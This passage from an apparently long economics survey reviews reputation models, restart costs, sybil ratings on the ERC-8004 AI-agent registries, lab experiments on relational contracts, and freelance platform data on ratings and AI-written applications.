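In the paper's numerical examples, *f* is 0.06, θ is 0.7, κ is 0.05 and *v*₀ is 0.01. When δ is 0.9, future fees on a given volume are worth 0.6 times that volume, while stealing it brings in 0.7 times. The restart cost offsets this difference for a small agent, but an agent with a volume above 0.45 gains more by stealing. Almost half of all combinations of score and depth give a volume above 0.45, and they are the ones clients trust most. In general, a better reputation makes cheating more tempting if θ(1 − δ) is greater than *f*, and less tempting if it is smaller.

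Gatta and colleagues also consider a stake, which is money that the agent locks up in proportion to its business and forfeits if it steals. If locking up the money costs 3% of the stake per period, their formula gives the following results:

| Discount factor δ | Volume above which stealing pays, without a stake | Smallest stake that prevents all stealing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 | 61% of volume |
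| 0.8 | 0.12 | 41% |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 8% |
| 0.95 | Never pays | None needed |

The formula is exact only if reputations never change, which would mean that an agent that restarts stays a beginner forever. When Gatta and colleagues solved the full problem by computer, the formula was accurate for reputations that adjust by 0.1% per period and became less accurate as the rate rose to 20%. Faster adjustment gives an agent with a perfect reputation even more reason to steal, because it can rebuild its reputation afterward.

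Letting a thief keep its old name can deter theft less than making it restart under a new one. If the theft counts as just one bad rating in a long record, most of the reputation survives. With δ at 0.9 and very slow adjustment, an agent would then steal in every period in which its volume exceeds about 0.08, even if each theft cost it 0.05. In the full solution, too, forcing a restart generally leaves fewer reputations at which stealing is worthwhile.

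A larger stake reduces effort among honest agents, because it makes extra business less profitable. Gatta and colleagues therefore recommend the smallest stake that prevents theft. They also find that effort falls as an agent's score rises, because further improvement brings in less business. Effort increases with the depth of the record, though, because clients reward a good score more when there is evidence behind it.

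The result on record depth conflicts with Holmström's model, in which workers with long records try less because one more week of work hardly changes the client's opinion. Gatta and colleagues instead give the latest feedback the same weight however deep the record is. Holmström's assumption is more accurate for a site that shows a simple average of all ratings, because each new rating changes the average less as ratings accumulate.

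The model's most questionable assumption is that clients give highly rated agents more business even when those agents are certain to steal it. A client who knew the numbers would keep each agent's volume below 0.45. The model also leaves out luck, so an honest agent never loses its reputation by accident.

### What a new name costs on a public registry

Public registries for AI agents can make it easy for a rejected agent to start again under a new name. In *ERC-8004*, De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) proposed a standard for three registries on a blockchain, a shared public ledger. One lists agents' identities, one records clients' ratings and one records independent checks of the agents' work. The standard went live on the Ethereum blockchain in January 2026, and anyone can register.

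*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) counted more than 170,000 agents registered on the Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base blockchains by mid-May. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) reports that blockchain-based markets had registered more than 550,000 by October. Most of the early registrations were placeholders. Only 3% of agents on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid registration file and at least one working service.

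The ratings are also unreliable. The registry stops owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can rate them from another wallet. Submitting a rating costs a median of 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two blockchains. A single top rating was enough to lift the typical rated agent above a threshold of 90. Over 98% of ratings included neither proof of payment nor a link to a task.

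Xiong and colleagues flagged between 59% and 91% of reviewers, depending on the blockchain, as probably part of coordinated campaigns. One sign was that reviewers' wallets had received their first money from the same source, which suggests common control without proving it. Without the flagged reviewers, 16% of rated agents on Ethereum, 78% on BNB Smart Chain and 87% on Base would have no ratings left.

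For the Friday report, restarting under a new name must cost about $56, even in the easier case. If clients trusted these ratings, an operator could replace a rejected agent with a perfectly rated one for a few cents plus the cost of registering. The operator could also buy an established identity, along with the record somebody else earned under it, because each identity is a token that its owner can sell.

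A draft of Ethereum's *ERC-8004* standard warns that fake clients can inflate ratings, and relies on other services to work out which reviewers deserve trust. It leaves penalties to whoever runs the independent checks. Xiong and colleagues found no working registry for those checks on any of the three blockchains as of May 2026.

### Ways to make a restart expensive

The main remedies raise the restart cost in different ways, and each keeps out some honest workers:

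| Remedy | What it adds to the restart cost | Whom it keeps out |
|---|---|---|
| Deposit | The money the worker forfeits | Workers without savings |
| Verified owner | The cost of getting another legal identity | People who need privacy or lack documents |
| Signed credential | The cost of a new credential, or nothing if the old one still counts | Able workers whom no issuer has tested |
| Limit on new agents | The income lost while the limit applies | Newcomers suited to large tasks |

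Charging everyone the same entry fee is a bad way to deter cheats when players differ in wealth. In one of Friedman and Resnick's examples, money matters a hundred times more to poor players than to rich ones. The fee would have to be at least 111 to deter a rich cheat, but a lifetime of cooperation is worth only 10 to a poor player, so poor players would stay out.

A stake proportional to the agent's business avoids much of this problem. In Gatta and colleagues' example with δ at 0.9, raising the direct restart cost from 0.05 to about 0.105 would prevent all theft. But if every new agent had to pay that amount to enter, a beginner working at its starting volume would take about 175 periods to earn it back in fees. The 8% stake also prevents all theft and requires only 0.0008 from the beginner.

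Somebody also has to decide when a worker forfeits the money. A client who keeps forfeited deposits has a reason to reject good work, as Shapiro and Stiglitz pointed out. In the public discussion thread for the *ERC-8004* standard, one contributor argued against a built-in deposit because it would not provide enough security for most uses without a way to verify work and settle disputes. Theft of funds is relatively easy to prove, but somebody has to check the prices to prove that a price report is stale.

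If a marketplace verifies who owns each name, workers can't escape a bad record by taking a new one. Friedman and Resnick describe a version that preserves privacy. An intermediary cryptographically signs one pseudonym per person for each marketplace, without seeing the pseudonym. Clients then distrust anyone without a signed pseudonym. In their model this restores full cooperation, although a cheat could still borrow a friend's identity. For AI agents, the check has to cover the operator, who could otherwise register every copy as a separate person.

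Linking registries to one another is a weaker measure. Under *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a proposal for connecting an agent's identities on several blockchains, penalties stay with the agent's main account even after it unlinks the identity that incurred them. Good ratings count only while the link is active. An operator can still escape the penalties by opening a new main account, unless something ties it to the old one.

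Credentials can make the problem worse. Tomašev and colleagues list certified capabilities among the requirements for delegation between AI agents. A certificate of ability helps an honest newcomer get work without a long record, but it also helps a returning cheat, whose abilities haven't changed. It therefore makes it easier to start over under a new name, unless the issuer can revoke it and recognize the same operator applying again. A proposed Ethereum standard for signed endorsements lets agents withdraw their support for another agent or refuse to rely on it. An agent that returned under a new name would escape the refusal but lose its endorsements.

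Limiting what a new agent may handle also reduces what it can steal. In AgentValve, the payment system that Zhang and colleagues propose, agents set limits on how much money they trust one another with. A payment goes through only if a chain of these limits, with enough room left, connects the payer to the recipient. The payment uses up that room until the payer gives feedback. Good feedback restores it, and bad feedback removes it permanently. If honest agents have extended two $10 limits to a group of cheats, they can have at most $20 at risk with that group at any time, however many names it uses. In tests with up to 10,000 fake identities, the amount at risk stayed within the limit.

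A new provider gets its first limit by paying a fee to one of the system's founding trusted agents, so honest newcomers pay dues here too. Limits also suit some tasks better than others. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that tasks requiring little background information are easier to give to less trusted agents, and that irreversible actions need stricter controls. The price report requires little background information and involves no irreversible action, but a limit on its size wouldn't reveal whether anyone had checked the prices.

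### Copies with separate records

An operator can run a hundred copies of the same AI agent under a hundred names. The copies share much of their ability because they run on the same model, but each name has its own record. Suppose no copy checks prices and half of careless reports pass. After five reports each, about three of the hundred will have a perfect record by luck. Five acceptances in a row raised the wholesaler's confidence in a single worker from 50% to 95%, but here the operator can discard the other 97 names and offer the wholesaler one of the three.

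A client who saw all 500 reports would notice that half had failed. Pooling the records solves this problem, but pooling them by model gives each operator little reason to do extra checking. If a hundred equally large operators use the same model and clients judge them all by one shared record, an operator pays the full cost of its extra checking but improves the shared record by only a hundredth as much as it would improve a record of its own. Evidence about ability therefore applies to every copy of the model with the same instructions and tools, unlike evidence about effort, which applies only to the operator who chose how much checking to pay for.

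To separate the two, clients need to know both the model and the operator behind each name. ERC-8004 shows which wallet owns an agent but doesn't tie the wallet to a person or company. On Ethereum, Xiong and colleagues found that 446 bulk transactions had created 15,607 agents, almost half the total, and that 1% of wallets owned 58.5% of all agents. Some of this concentration comes from platforms that register agents for their customers. But an operator who keeps a stock of well-rated names can switch to the next one as soon as a client rejects the first, and lose almost nothing.

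## Experiments with people as workers and as clients

Workers can't build up or lose a record if clients can't recognize them. Brown, Falk and Fehr (2004) created this situation in a Zurich laboratory for *Relational Contracts and the Nature of Market Interactions*. In some sessions, participants got a new identity number every round, so clients couldn't tell whom they had hired before. In others, each participant kept the same number throughout.

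### When clients can recognize past workers

Each session had seven clients and ten workers, all students, so at least three workers went without a job in every round. A client offered a fixed payment and named the effort they wanted, from 1 to 10. The offer could go to one worker or to everybody. A worker who accepted kept the payment regardless of how much effort they then chose to make. Each extra unit of effort was worth 10 points to the client and cost the worker between 1 and 3.

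Everyone knew that there would be exactly 15 rounds. If people cared only about their own earnings, and knew this about one another, the reasoning back from the last round would lead every worker to choose an effort of 1 every time. In a third set of sessions, the experimenters enforced whatever effort the client had asked for. Brown, Falk and Fehr (2011), in *Competition and Relational Contracts*, report these averages for the 238 participants:

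| | Effort | Pay | Client's gain per job | Worker's gain per job | Jobs in relationships of six rounds or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers keep their number | 6.9 | 40.1 | 29 | 29 | 45% |
| New number every round | 3.3 | 24.3 | 9 | 21 | None |
| Effort enforced | 9.3 | 33.3 | 60 | 17 | 4% |

Workers' effort more than doubled when clients could recognize past workers, and clients punished workers mainly by not making them another offer. A worker who delivered the requested effort got another offer from the same client 80% of the time. Each extra unit of effort was associated with a chance of another offer about nine percentage points higher.

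On average, a client's best offer to last round's worker was 48.9 points, while the best offer open to all workers was 25.4. A dismissed worker who took an open offer lost about half their pay, and one who found no job got 5 points for the round.

Clients also adjusted the pay of workers they kept. When a worker put in one extra unit of effort, which cost the worker at most 3 points, the client's next offer was about 5 points higher. Part of this link may come from generous clients, who paid well, got high effort in return and went on paying well.

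Even when clients couldn't recognize workers, average effort was 3.3 rather than 1, because some people work harder for a client who pays them well. Paying more hardly benefited the client, though, since ten extra points of pay went with 1.1 extra units of effort, worth 11 points. When workers kept their numbers, so that clients could recognize them, the same ten points went with 1.4 extra units, worth 14.

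Fair-minded workers may also explain why the threat of losing future work was effective even though everybody knew which round was the last. A selfish worker could imitate them to keep the client, as in the reputation models of 1982, and stop imitating them near the end. Effort fell in the last five rounds when workers kept their ID numbers, but not when they got new ones. According to the breakdown in Brown and colleagues' appendix, 40% of the workers whom nobody could recognize left the client at least 30% of the gains from the job. The text of the paper gives this figure as 60%, which is the share who left less.

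Shapiro and Stiglitz argued that dismissal is a punishment only if jobs are scarce. To test this, Brown and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten clients and seven workers, so that every worker could easily find another job. Average effort hardly changed, falling from 6.9 to 6.7. But workers turned down 28% of renewal offers, up from 2%, and long relationships accounted for only 23% of jobs.

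The threat of losing the client was weaker when workers were scarce. Letting clients recognize workers then raised effort by only 1.8 units, from 4.9 to 6.7, compared with 3.6 units when jobs were scarce. Higher pay made up the difference, because clients who competed for workers paid an average of 54.2 points and many workers put in more effort in return. Clients can therefore still get high effort under full employment, but they have to pay much more for it. Their gain per job fell from 29 to 13.

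These experiments tested the threat of losing future work under conditions that were unusually favorable to it. After each round, the client saw exactly how much effort the worker had made, so clients never mistook careless work for careful work, and no worker lost a job through bad luck. The wholesaler who orders the Friday price report can't see effort this clearly, and so might keep a careless worker or drop a careful one who was unlucky.

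### Clients who don't punish bad work

For the threat to work, clients must also carry it out. In *When No Bad Deed Goes Punished*, Davies and Fafchamps (2017) ran a similar experiment in the United Kingdom and Ghana. Workers chose low, medium or high effort. High effort cost the worker 6 points and gave the client 40, while low effort cost nothing and gave the client 5. Clients and workers played five-round games, either in pairs or in markets with three of each.

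Before learning how much effort the worker had made, each client had to decide whether they would rehire the worker after low, medium or high effort, and at what pay. Davies and Fafchamps could therefore see how a client would have reacted to low effort even when the worker had worked hard.

British clients rewarded high effort and punished low effort, while Ghanaian clients kept offering high pay to workers who had chosen low effort, and often lost money. The share of selfish workers was similar in the two countries, so the difference in effort came mainly from how clients behaved. Competition for workers didn't significantly raise effort. Letting clients see one another's experiences with each worker didn't either, since a bad record doesn't hurt a worker if clients make the same offer anyway.

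The experiment doesn't explain why the clients behaved so differently. Davies and Fafchamps mention that only about 20% of working Ghanaians were wage employees in 2012–13, which may have shaped what participants expected of an employer.

Even when clients do punish, a public record may add little to what they remember themselves. Davies and Fafchamps describe a 2005 experiment by Falk and colleagues in which all clients could see every worker's past performance. Workers made more effort than when clients had no records at all, but lasting relationships with a single client remained important.

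### Services that clients can't judge afterward

Economists call a service a credence good when the client has to take the expert's word for what was needed. A motorist whose car still won't start after a repair knows that the repair was too small, but if the car runs, the motorist can't tell whether a cheaper repair would have been enough. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2009; final version 2011) reports an experiment with 936 participants on markets for such services.

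The experiment varied two protections for clients. Under liability, the seller must provide a treatment that solves the problem. Under verifiability, the client can see which treatment the seller provided, so the seller can't charge for a treatment they didn't provide. In theory, either protection is enough to make the market efficient. In the experiment, liability made a crucial difference and verifiability only a minor one.

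Letting sellers build a reputation had little effect, as theory predicted. Competition reduced prices and maximized trade, but it didn't make the market more efficient when sellers weren't liable.

The condition for the Friday report helps explain why reputation has little effect here. If the client is equally satisfied with a necessary repair and an unnecessary one, *q*₁ equals *q*₀, and the threat of losing future work has no effect, however valuable the client is. Liability partly disciplines the worker without relying on the client's judgment, because it rules out repairs that are too small.

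The wholesaler is in a better position than the motorist because the wholesaler finds out about some stale prices. Otherwise, the wholesaler would renew a careless worker as readily as a careful one.

### The value of a first evaluation

A newcomer to a freelance platform has no record, and may never get the first job needed to build one. Suppose half of newcomers are diligent and half are careless, with the usual pass rates of 90% and 50%. A newcomer's report then has a 70% chance of passing. If hiring is worthwhile only when that chance is at least 75%, clients won't hire any newcomers.

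After a single accepted report, the chance that the worker's next report passes would rise to almost 76%, and clients would then hire the worker. But to produce this information, the first client would have to hire the worker at a likely loss. Most of the benefit would go to the worker and later clients, who wouldn't pay the first client for it.

Amanda Pallais tested this idea on oDesk, a freelance platform that later became Upwork. In *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets* (2014), she hired 952 randomly selected workers for short data-entry jobs, then published either a coarse or a detailed evaluation of each. Random hiring separates the effect of having a record from the workers' ability. Simply comparing workers with and without a record would confuse the two, because clients normally pick the applicants who look best.

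The job and its evaluation substantially improved the workers' later employment, and detailed evaluations helped more than coarse ones. Some of these gains could have come from work that would otherwise have gone to other applicants, so Pallais also estimated the effect on the whole market. She found that the benefits exceeded the cost of the experiment under plausible assumptions.

Newcomers could in principle pay for their own first evaluation by working for less. But a human worker can't afford to do this for long, and some platforms set a minimum rate. An AI agent's operator can give away a hundred price reports and pay only for the computing. This gets a new agent evaluated more cheaply, but an operator returning under a new name can make the same offer.

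A first evaluation helps a good newcomer much less on a platform where clients are reluctant to criticize and almost everybody gets five stars, a problem the next section covers.

### When the client refuses to pay for good work

In the Zurich experiment, clients couldn't cheat because they had to pay whatever they had offered. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a client could refuse to pay for any reason or none and still keep the work. Workers had no way to appeal, and each rejection lowered their approval rate.

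Many workers protected themselves with Turkopticon, an independent website where they rated clients. *Can Reputation Discipline the Gig Economy?* (Benson, Sojourner and Umyarov, 2020) tested its effects in three ways.

Benson and colleagues first created 36 clients on Mechanical Turk and gave each of them 8 to 12 good ratings, 8 to 12 bad ratings or none. Clients with good ratings recruited workers about 50% faster than those with none and twice as fast as those with bad ratings, and the quality of the work they received was no lower. The researchers estimated that, to recruit as fast as a well-rated client, an unrated client would have to pay about twice as much and a badly rated one almost three times as much. These estimates depend on a 2010 measurement of how strongly workers respond to pay. If workers respond more strongly than that, the necessary raise is smaller.

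The second test checked whether the ratings were accurate. One research assistant picked jobs at random from clients with good, bad and no ratings, and another did them without knowing the ratings, so the client's reputation couldn't affect the quality of the work. All three groups promised about the same pay per job. But the assistant who did the jobs effectively earned 40% more per hour from well-rated clients than from badly rated ones, because the well-rated clients' jobs took less time and those clients were more likely to pay. Unfair treatment was common and consistent enough from job to job that workers could gain a lot by avoiding the worst clients.

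For the third test, Benson and colleagues looked at what happened when Turkopticon's servers crashed. Small clients with good ratings attracted far fewer workers, while well-known clients with good ratings attracted more, presumably because workers who could no longer look up ratings turned to clients they already trusted. Clients with bad ratings were largely unaffected.

That last result suggests a limit to how well ratings discipline clients. Benson and colleagues estimate that about 55% of people looking for jobs used Turkopticon. Even if all of them avoid a client who rejects good work, that client can still hire from the other 45%. The tests show that good ratings help honest clients recruit and that workers benefit from reading ratings, but they don't show any client treating workers better to protect a rating.

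There is some laboratory evidence that clients respond to this incentive. Brown and colleagues cite a 2007 experiment by Wu and Roe in which lasting relationships motivated clients to pay the wages they had promised. A client who cheated in such a relationship would lose a good worker, whereas a client on Mechanical Turk could usually replace one stranger with another.

### When an AI judges the work

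Judging work takes time, which is one reason clients accept so much of it unread. An AI can judge work almost for free. In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) paid $6,480 for three graduate students to grade about 4,000 image captions, and the students spent an average of 54 hours each. ChatGPT graded the same captions for $11.67, and writing and running the program took a day.

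Almog and colleagues recruited 208 people in the United States on Prolific in November 2024 to write the captions. Each person captioned 20 photographs of everyday scenes for $8, plus $1 for every caption that ranked in the top 30% for its photograph. The captions had to be interesting and accurate, and they had to show effort. Half of the workers knew that ChatGPT would decide who got the bonuses, and the other half expected a human judge. ChatGPT and the students both graded every caption, but only the promised judge's grades counted for the bonuses.

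| Average per caption | Human judge expected | AI judge expected |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 229 characters | 251 characters |
| Time spent | 94 seconds | 85 seconds |
| Share containing pasted text | 10.4% | 20.1% |
| ChatGPT's grade, out of 9 | 6.32 | 6.05 |
| Students' grade, out of 9 | 4.97 | 5.07 |

Almog and colleagues conclude that workers produce more under an AI judge but that quality is lower for a given length. The drop in quality appears only after adjusting for length. The students gave slightly higher grades to the workers who expected an AI judge, but they also liked long captions, giving about one extra point for every 100 characters. The extra 22 characters these workers wrote therefore added about 0.2 points, so captions of equal length were about 0.1 points worse under the AI judge.

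A client who wanted captions that people rate highly did slightly better with the AI judge, but one who wanted short captions did worse. The simple comparisons of grades seem to treat all the captions as independent, although each worker wrote 20 of them, so the small difference in the students' grades is less certain than it looks. The results adjusted for length allow for this.

The increase in pasting is more worrying for a client who wants to know who did the work. Workers may have expected a human judge to disapprove of outside help. When Almog and colleagues asked participants whether they had used a tool like ChatGPT, 13 said yes. When the researchers offered $1 for correctly predicting whether AI-detection software would flag any of the captions, 29 expected it to. But pasting doesn't explain the lower grades from ChatGPT, which preferred the captions written for a human judge whether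 or not they contained pasted text.

In *Algorithm Aversion in Prosocial Tasks*, Abel, Dawi and colleagues (2026) found that only some workers put in less effort when they expected an AI to judge their work. They asked 1,491 volunteers to write a message encouraging people to donate to a food bank. Some volunteers expected a group of people to judge their message, and others expected an AI to judge it. Under each type of judge, some could also earn up to $1 depending on the message's score, plus $10 if it ranked among the best 20.

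Among volunteers who could earn money, those with an AI judge spent 23 seconds less on their message. Among those who could not, the difference was 7 seconds and could be due to chance. Volunteers who cared less about food shortages than others in the sample spent 36 to 40 seconds less under an AI judge, a drop of 12% to 14%, whether or not they could earn money. Abel and colleagues found no effect among volunteers who cared more.

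Pay didn't close the gap between the AI judge and the human judges, but it did raise effort. Paid volunteers with an AI judge still spent about 19 seconds longer on average than unpaid volunteers with human judges.

The volunteers mainly doubted that the AI could recognize a good message, and these doubts explained much more of the drop in effort than concerns about fairness or transparency did. That fits the condition for the Friday report, except that here the worker's belief is what matters. If workers think the judge can't tell good work from bad, effort seems pointless to them, even if the judge is accurate.

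Abel and colleagues tried to change this belief by telling some volunteers that the AI would look for sympathetic, moving and relatable messages. These volunteers believed the AI valued emotional language more, but they didn't trust its judgment more or work harder.

The effect on message quality was small. An extra 162 seconds of writing was associated with a rise in quality of only 0.08 standard deviations, so 23 seconds would make almost no difference. Human readers rated unpaid volunteers' messages slightly lower when an AI was the judge, but the evidence for this is weak.

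A week later, participants learned whether their message had scored above or below the median, and Abel and colleagues invited them to write a campaign slogan without extra pay. Among participants who scored below the median, those judged by an AI made less effort than those judged by humans, although the difference was statistically significant only among unpaid volunteers. Participants who scored above the median showed no significant difference. A rejection by an AI may therefore discourage a worker more than the same rejection by a person, which matters if the client wants the worker to improve and try again.

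In both experiments, the worker's earnings never depended on keeping a client. A worker who could lose years of future income may take an AI's verdict more seriously. The judges were GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and workers may have more trust in the far more capable models of late 2026.

### How people react to errors by AI and by humans

Clients seem to hold AI and human workers to different standards, but which one they favor varies. In 2015 Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes often avoided it, even when it made better predictions than a human. In other experiments, people followed an algorithm's advice more readily than a person's. Irlenbusch (2026), in *Human Trust in AI*, surveys economic experiments since 2020 and concludes that people have no general tendency to distrust AI or defer to it. They sometimes reject useful systems and sometimes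 rely on deficient ones, depending on incentives and what they know about the system.

Clients can learn to correct such mistakes over repeated decisions. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) measured how fast they do so. Each of 240 participants decided 30 times whether to accept an AI's output or do the work alone. The tasks were checking grammar, planning trips and answering questions about images. The AI's answers came from a script, so its accuracy on each type of task was fixed.

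Participants changed their opinion of the AI's accuracy in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule implies. That opinion largely determined whether they accepted its work.

In the earlier example, one rejected report lowered the wholesaler's trust in a new worker from 50% to 17%, enough to end the relationship. If the wholesaler's trust had fallen only half as far, to 33%, the wholesaler would have kept ordering. Reacting more slowly saves a diligent worker from dismissal after one unlucky week, but it also lets a careless worker stay longer.

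The findings of slow learning and strong reactions to mistakes are compatible because the experiments measured different things. Biswas and colleagues compared people's beliefs with a mathematical benchmark, while Dietvorst and colleagues looked at whether people chose the algorithm or a human. Biswas and colleagues had no human worker for comparison, and people revise many kinds of beliefs too slowly, so the slow learning they found doesn't show that people treat AI differently.

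Participants also carried their opinion of the AI from one type of task to the next. If their estimate of its accuracy at the end of one task was ten points higher, they started the next with an estimate three to four points higher. This may have been reasonable, although Biswas and colleagues expected a rational user to start afresh with each task. Good performance at grammar may be some evidence of skill at planning, and participants may not have known that the experimenters had set the AI's accuracy separately for each task. Similarly, a client who learns that a worker is careless with prices has reason to worry about the worker's invoices.

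The double standard is clearer when people judge AI systems that weren't involved in the mistake. Biswas and colleagues cite a study by Manoli and colleagues in which people saw either one AI or one human behave harmfully. The AI's behavior reduced trust in AI systems in general more than the human's reduced trust in people in general. Distrusting every AI because one failed makes as little sense as refusing to hire anyone after one bad worker, though it is reasonable to distrust other copies of the same model, since they share its faults.

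*Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026), however, cites studies in which people blamed an AI less than a human for the same moral violation. People also punished decision-makers less for a bad outcome if the decision-makers had delegated the task to a machine. A manager who expects this leniency has less reason to look closely at an AI agent's work or to replace the agent after a failure.

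In two experiments with 5,639 participants, Hüholt and Szech asked people to choose between two real donations: a mosquito net for one child or vitamin supplements for seven. Participants could make the choice themselves or delegate it, some to another person and others to an AI. Those offered an AI delegated significantly more often than those offered a person, although the experimenters had told them nothing about how the AI worked or how good it was.

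People who could delegate to the AI also rated its moral abilities more highly, especially when the donation was real. Hüholt and Szech interpret the higher ratings as a way to justify handing over responsibility. Participants who delegated never learned which charity got the money, so they had no result to accept or reject.

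## What freelance platform records show

Freelance platforms have recorded millions of hiring decisions by clients who were spending their own money. These records cover far more people, over much longer periods, than any laboratory experiment. But the clients chose their workers themselves, and nobody measured how carefully the workers did the job.

### How much a five-star rating tells a client

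Most ratings on these platforms are excellent. *Bidding for Reputation* (Cui, 2025) found that about 80% of ratings in a 2018 sample of programming jobs on Freelancer.com, one of the largest platforms, were five out of five stars. Cui therefore sorts ratings into two categories, five stars and anything lower.

Freelancers' high ratings may reflect good work or generous clients. Filippas, Horton and Golden studied ratings on a large online labor market in *Reputation Inflation* (2022). Average public ratings rose substantially over the years. Clients also gave private feedback, which they knew the freelancer wouldn't see, and it was less flattering. Some clients who privately reported a bad experience still gave the freelancer a high public rating. When the platform later began to publish averages of the private feedback, those scores started to rise too. Apparently, clients don't like to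 damage a freelancer's livelihood, so they rate more generously when their rating could do so.

Suppose the clients in the Friday price report example are this generous, and give five stars to half of the reports that deserve fewer. A diligent worker then gets five stars 95% of the time instead of 90%, and a careless worker 75% of the time instead of 50%. A careless worker is still five times as likely as a diligent one to get a low rating, so each low rating is as informative as before, but clients give half as many.

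Ratings now discourage carelessness only half as strongly, because carelessness raises the risk of a low rating by 20 percentage points instead of 40. If a low rating is the only penalty, a clean record must be worth 5.6 times the effort of checking the prices, rather than 2.8 times, to keep the worker careful.

A platform doesn't necessarily want to fix inflated ratings. It earns a commission on each contract, and clients who see many five-star applicants may be more willing to hire one. The platform loses money from the inflation only later, if disappointed clients leave.

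### Bidding low to build a record

Newcomers have no ratings, so they compete on price. Cui followed more than 100,000 workers as they submitted 2.7 million bids for 83,000 PHP programming jobs between June and December 2018. New workers started with low bids and raised them after good reviews. They also raised them after bad reviews, though by less.

Employers chose the same worker more often when that worker had more good reviews. Bad reviews also helped a little, presumably because they show experience. Workers therefore have less reason to return under a new name. A worker with one mediocre review who did so would lose that small advantage and have to go through the period of low bids again. However, Cui counts four stars as a bad review, and a one-star review might well be worse than none.

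How much employers pay for a worker's record is hard to measure, because workers who bid high may be better in ways the data don't show. Cui gets around this by using changes in exchange rates. Workers usually bid in US dollars. When the Indian rupee rises against the dollar, workers in India need more dollars to cover the same costs at home, so they raise their bids for a reason unrelated to their ability.

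Cui estimates that employers will pay 22 to 24 percentage points more for a worker with five good reviews than for one with none. About half of this premium reflects higher expected quality, and the other half skills learned on the job. The split relies on the assumption that workers learn as much from jobs that end in bad reviews as from jobs that end in good ones. If they learn more from jobs that go well, the share attributed to quality includes some of that learning.

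A worker who bids low to get reviewed bears the whole cost but receives only part of the benefit. In one of Cui's examples, the worker gets 35% of the value of a first review and future employers get the rest. Workers therefore invest too little in building their records, which fits the results of Pallais's experiment with first evaluations.

They still invest enough to make a large difference. Cui used the estimated model to simulate a market in which workers consider only the current job when they bid. Compared with that market, the real one has 52% more reviewed workers and four times as many matches between workers and employers. These figures depend on the model being accurate, because nobody has observed a platform where workers ignore future jobs.

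The platform could also subsidize employers who hire workers without reviews. A 30% subsidy would maximize the combined gains of workers, employers and the platform, raising them by 22%. The platform would earn the most with a 20% subsidy, because it pays the full subsidy but collects only a commission on the extra business. The smaller subsidy would still achieve 80% of the possible improvement.

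### When a tailored application stopped meaning anything

Before ChatGPT, a newcomer could also stand out by writing an application that clearly responded to the job posting. Writing one takes time, and it can reveal ability if able workers find it easier. Economists call such an action a signal, following Michael Spence's 1973 work on education.

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studies what happened to this signal when language models made it almost effortless to produce. The data cover 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs, which were posted on Freelancer.com between January 2021 and July 2024 with budgets of $30 to $250.

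To measure tailoring, Galdin and Silbert had a language model answer nine questions about each application and score each answer 0, 1 or 2. Five questions were about the particular job, such as whether the worker had read the details, understood the goal and avoided stock phrases. The other four were about relevant skills, experience, grammar and a professional tone. The job-specific answers counted double, and the total was rescaled to run from 0 to 18. If less than 4% of the text had been changed from another application by the same worker, the job-specific scores were set to zero. In a small test, the model's scores differed from a human reader's no more than two human readers' scores differed from each other.

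The platform also recorded when each worker opened the job posting and when they applied, and Galdin and Silbert used the time between the two as a rough measure of effort. Before ChatGPT, it averaged only about a minute and a half. Workers who took longer wrote more tailored applications, and the same worker's applications were more tailored when they took longer.

| | Before ChatGPT | March to July 2024 |
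|---|---|---|
| Average time from opening the posting to applying | 88 seconds | 65 seconds |
| Average tailoring score, out of 18 | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Price cut that helps as much as a typical rise in tailoring | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Price cut that helps as much as a typical rise in reputation score | $27.96 | $46.24 |
| Higher chance of a five-star result per extra point of tailoring | 1.7 percentage points | None |

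A typical rise here means one standard deviation. Applications written with Freelancer.com's own AI tool scored an average of 11.9, which very few people had reached before. Applications still varied enough in 2024 for employers to tell them apart, but the differences no longer predicted who would do the job well.

Time spent on an application still predicted a five-star result in 2024. Doubling it was associated with a chance 3.2 percentage points higher, compared with about 3.5 points before ChatGPT. But employers saw only the text of an application, not how long the worker had spent on it. The text used to reflect that time, but among applications written with the AI tool, those that took longer scored slightly lower for tailoring.

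Galdin and Silbert then estimated who loses when written applications no longer signal ability. They built a model of the pre-ChatGPT market, in which able workers find it easier to write good applications, and simulated the same market without written applications. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

Able workers can't easily make up for the lost signal by bidding lower, because they also tend to have higher costs, probably including the better-paid work they would give up elsewhere. Average wages fall by 5% and workers' total gains by 4%. Employers end up almost exactly as well off as before, because they get less able workers but pay them less. They may therefore have little reason to replace the signal, even though the best workers badly need a replacement.

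The simulation probably overstates the damage up to 2024, because tailoring still had some value to employers then. Galdin and Silbert also infer ability indirectly, from how workers bid and how much effort they put into applying, and nobody assessed the finished code. Differences in reputation and other visible characteristics explain only about 3% of the variation in this ability. If that is right, reputation is a poor substitute for the application. However, ability in the model is specific to each job, so reputation could still be a good guide to a worker's general reliability.

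### What employers looked at instead

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, looked more closely at the same platform before and after it launched its AI tool for writing applications on April 19, 2023. Their data cover 5.5 million bids for PHP and internet marketing jobs from January to September 2023. After the launch, workers used the tool to write about 17% of all applications. Cui and colleagues measured tailoring by the keyword overlap between the application and the job posting.

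At first, using the tool raised workers' chance of a callback, meaning a private conversation started by the employer, by about half. The benefit of having access to the tool faded after two months, although the applications remained as tailored as before. Workers who used to send generic applications improved the most, so the tool narrowed the differences that employers had relied on.

Across the whole market, the link between tailoring and callbacks fell by 51%, and the link with job offers fell by 79%. Cui and colleagues report that employers turned to workers' review scores instead. Freelancer.com calculates these scores from past reviews and uses them to set the order in which employers see applicants.

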